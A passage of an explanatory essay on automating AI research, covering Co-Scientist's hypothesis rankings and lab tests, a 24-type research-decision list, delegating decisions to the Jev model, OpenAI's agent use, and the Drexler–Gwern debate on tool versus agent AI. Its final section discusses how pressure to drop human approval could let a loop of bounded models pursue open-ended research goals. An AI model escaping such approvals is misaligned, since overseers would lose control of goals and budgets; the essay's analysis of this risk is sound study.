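Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses rose as the system ran longer. This is weak evidence of better science, because Gemini also judged the matches, and the agents may only have become better at producing hypotheses that Gemini picks. Gottweis and colleagues also had experts rank the output of Co-Scientist and three ordinary language models on 11 goals. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36 (where 1 is best), but experts with no preference would have given it an average of 2.5.

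Laboratory tests give better evidence that some of the hypotheses were good. Oncologists chose five of the 30 top-ranked candidate drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia to test, and three of the five inhibited cancer cells in a dish. In a harder version, Co-Scientist proposed drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence for this disease. Experts chose three, and one worked. It took effect in one line of leukaemia cells at about an eighteenth of the concentration needed in non-leukaemia cells, but two other leukaemia lines were less sensitive than the non-leukaemia cells.

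These tests don't show that a high rank predicts success, because nobody tested low-ranked drugs for comparison. The experts also made the final choice, so any success reflects their judgment as well as the tournament ranking.

A question about how certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria provides a cleaner test of the ranking. The scientists who set the question had already found an answer but not yet published it, and Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding. This is only one case, though, and the scientists already knew the question had an interesting answer.

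### Listing research decisions as separate questions

Foster's ranker and Co-Scientist's tournament both select which candidate to pursue. Automating the rest of a director's job would require a list of the other decisions. *Decision-Centric Research* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists 24 types of decision, each a separate question about a written summary of the project's research question, hypotheses, method, experiments, evidence and claims. Zeng and colleagues gave ten of the types a fixed set of answers and tested models on them.

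| Category | Tested | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the project | Its stage; how complete the record is | Its main objective; which open problems matter most |
| Evidence | Whether there is enough; whether the claims match it | Whether an experiment is valid; whether a result is anomalous; whether it might not reproduce |
| Planning | The next action; when to stop | Which action is most urgent; whether to revise the plan |
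| Strategy | Whether to continue, modify, branch or abandon | Revising the hypothesis; changing the scope; changing the kind of method |
| Running the agent | Which model to use | Which tool to use; whether to check its own work; whether to carry on |
| Involving people | Whether an adviser should review the work; whether the user should confirm | When to consult an expert |

They trained a very small language model on the ten types and tested it on a research field that was not in its training data. The model gave the expected answer 89.4% of the time. A version given the research question but not the rest of the summary scored 27.8%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much larger model without this training, scored 36.4%.

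These scores are weak evidence about research taste, because a program generated all 2,000 cases and set the answers by fixed rules. The small model had learned the rules from examples, whereas DeepSeek had not been given them. In a check on an earlier version with three types of decision, another model answered 60 cases without being given the rules. Its answers matched the rules in 15 cases, or 25%, when random guessing would match about 23%.

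The small model scored 100% on when to stop and 97% on whether to continue, modify, branch or abandon. Real projects have almost no reliable labels for those decisions. A rule can label every case, but someone still has to show that following it leads to better research.

### Decisions that resist listing

Zeng and colleagues define a research decision as a recurring choice that can be posed as a question about the project's record. The question must have a set type of answer and a defensible way to score it. This definition excludes one-off choices and those for which nobody can say what the right answer was.

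Such a list can't easily include noticing that the research question itself is wrong. The untested types include changing the scope and revising the hypothesis, so a system could include questions about both, but something has to trigger those questions. In the process that Zeng and colleagues describe, selecting the type of decision is a separate step that comes before the trained model is used. Even a model that answers all 24 questions perfectly won't help if the system has it decide when to stop but the decision needed is whether the experiment measures the right thing.

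The record can also omit evidence of a problem. In the arithmetic example, the engineer never logged her suspicion, so a system checking whether the result was anomalous would have had only the improved score as evidence.

One remedy is to check at regular intervals whether the question is wrong, but this could produce too many false alarms. Suppose the question is wrong at one check in 100, and the judge detects 80% of these cases but also raises the alarm at 10% of the other checks. Only about 7% of its alarms would be correct. That may be acceptable if each alarm leads to an hour's investigation, but not if each one restarts the project.

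The system must also act on a correct alarm, which the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied mostly failed to do.

### Handing decisions to a separate model

Even if each decision on the list had a good judge, the judges might not work well together. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Jev Helps and Hurts* with Jev, a model designed to choose between given options and attach probabilities to them. They identified ten kinds of decision in agents' work and gave selected ones to Jev, while one of six ordinary language models did everything else. The tasks were answering questions from office documents, moving objects around a simulated house, and editing spreadsheets, none of which is research.

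In the simulated house, the effect of each decision depended on which other decisions Jev was making. The table shows the results when GPT-5.4 mini did the rest of the work.

| Decisions handed to Jev | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 79.9% |
| What to do with an object in hand | 77.6% |
| Where to search | 89.6% |
| Where to search, and what to do with an object in hand | 97.0% |
| Where to search, and whether to pick an object up | 82.1% |

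Letting Jev decide what to do with an object did slight harm by itself but helped once Jev was also directing the search. A laboratory that tested each decision separately would have rejected that change. The choices in a research project may be linked similarly. For example, a good judge of when to stop may help little if another judge keeps proposing experiments that can't settle the question.

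Jev's checks on finished spreadsheets helped the weakest model and hurt the others. GPT-5.4 mini's success rate rose from 60.0% to 66.4%, while GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from 87.9% to 81.1%. In one case, Jev rejected a spreadsheet in which Sol had correctly left some cells blank, and Sol then filled them in.

A reviewer who is equally good with both models could still help the weaker one and hurt the stronger one. Suppose the review leads each model to correct 20% of its wrong answers and spoil 5% of its right ones. A model that starts at 60% accuracy gains 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 5 = 5 points. One that starts at 88% loses 2 points, because it has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to spoil. An outside judge who helps a novice researcher could therefore hold back an expert, even if the judge is equally accurate with both.

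Some of the gains did not come from Jev's judgment. On the office documents, GPT-5.4 mini answered 20 of 133 questions correctly at first and 28 after Wu and colleagues added a step that recalculated the answer with code. Adding a check by either Jev or GPT-5.4 mini raised this only to 29. To test whether a new ranking step chooses well, a laboratory should compare the system with a version that makes a random or simpler choice at that step, as Foster and colleagues did.

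### What OpenAI delegates

By OpenAI's own account, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour in mid-August 2026. OpenAI sorted the agents' output into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Use grew in every phase between January and August, notably for technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the output.

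That share understates how much influence the agents could have, because a decision takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out. OpenAI's statement that people still judge which ideas to pursue is better evidence that it had not handed over research direction. Over the previous six months, people had also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

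OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. If that number keeps rising, people will have more results to judge and more choices to make, which gives the laboratory a reason to delegate some of those choices as well.

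### Whether the assembly is still a set of tools

A laboratory might hand over those choices to separate models, one at a time. Eric Drexler, who studies the long-term prospects of technology, thinks AI could develop in roughly this way. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk at EA Global (2018), he described AI research speeding up piece by piece through a growing range of AI services, eventually including services that develop new ones. On this view, people could build agents with their own goals, but progress would not depend on such agents.

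The writer Gwern Branwen expects pressure in the other direction. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* defines a tool AI as one that only supplies information, such as a classification or prediction, while people approve and carry out every action. Gwern argues that tool AIs will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than agents that act for themselves. He reasons that all problems are ultimately reinforcement learning problems, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions.

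The loop that Foster and colleagues built fits parts of both accounts. Each component looks like one of Drexler's services, and no single component pursues a goal for 24 hours. For instance, the ranker that only reads receives two programs and some history, returns one letter, and keeps no memory of the comparison.

But the whole loop does pursue a goal. It records its results, builds on the best of them, and chooses and runs the next experiment on its own. Foster and colleagues define an agent as a system that can act autonomously in its environment to achieve its design objectives. The loop as a whole meets that definition, though inspecting the models one by one would not reveal this. It also isn't a tool in Gwern's sense, because no person approves the ranker's choice. The tree of past results keeps the project continuous, so the loop would carry on even if a laboratory replaced the ranker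 halfway through.

The pilots offer some support for Gwern's claim about intelligence, since the ranker judged much better when it could act to get information. But a ranker that only read still achieved 42% of the possible gain. Nobody trained the ranker by reinforcement learning for this job, so the pilots do not test Gwern's broader claim about why agents will win.

Human approval would also slow this loop a great deal. One of its trees can contain hundreds of programs. If a person took ten minutes to approve each of 200 runs, the approvals alone would take 33 hours, longer than the whole attempt. Approval would add much less delay where experiments are slow and few. In Co-Scientist's leukaemia study, an expert spent less than an hour writing the goal, and the final selection of drugs took about three hours. The pressure to remove people is therefore likely to be strongest in computational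 research, including AI research.

The loop's outer limits fit Drexler's picture better, because people chose the task and the measure of success, and the loop stops after 24 hours. Those limits could disappear without any change to the ranker. If another model chose the tasks and started a new attempt whenever one finished, each part would still do a small, bounded job, but the research would have no set end. A laboratory can prevent this by having people approve each new goal, measure of success and budget. These approvals would take little time, because such choices come up far less often than the choice of the next run.
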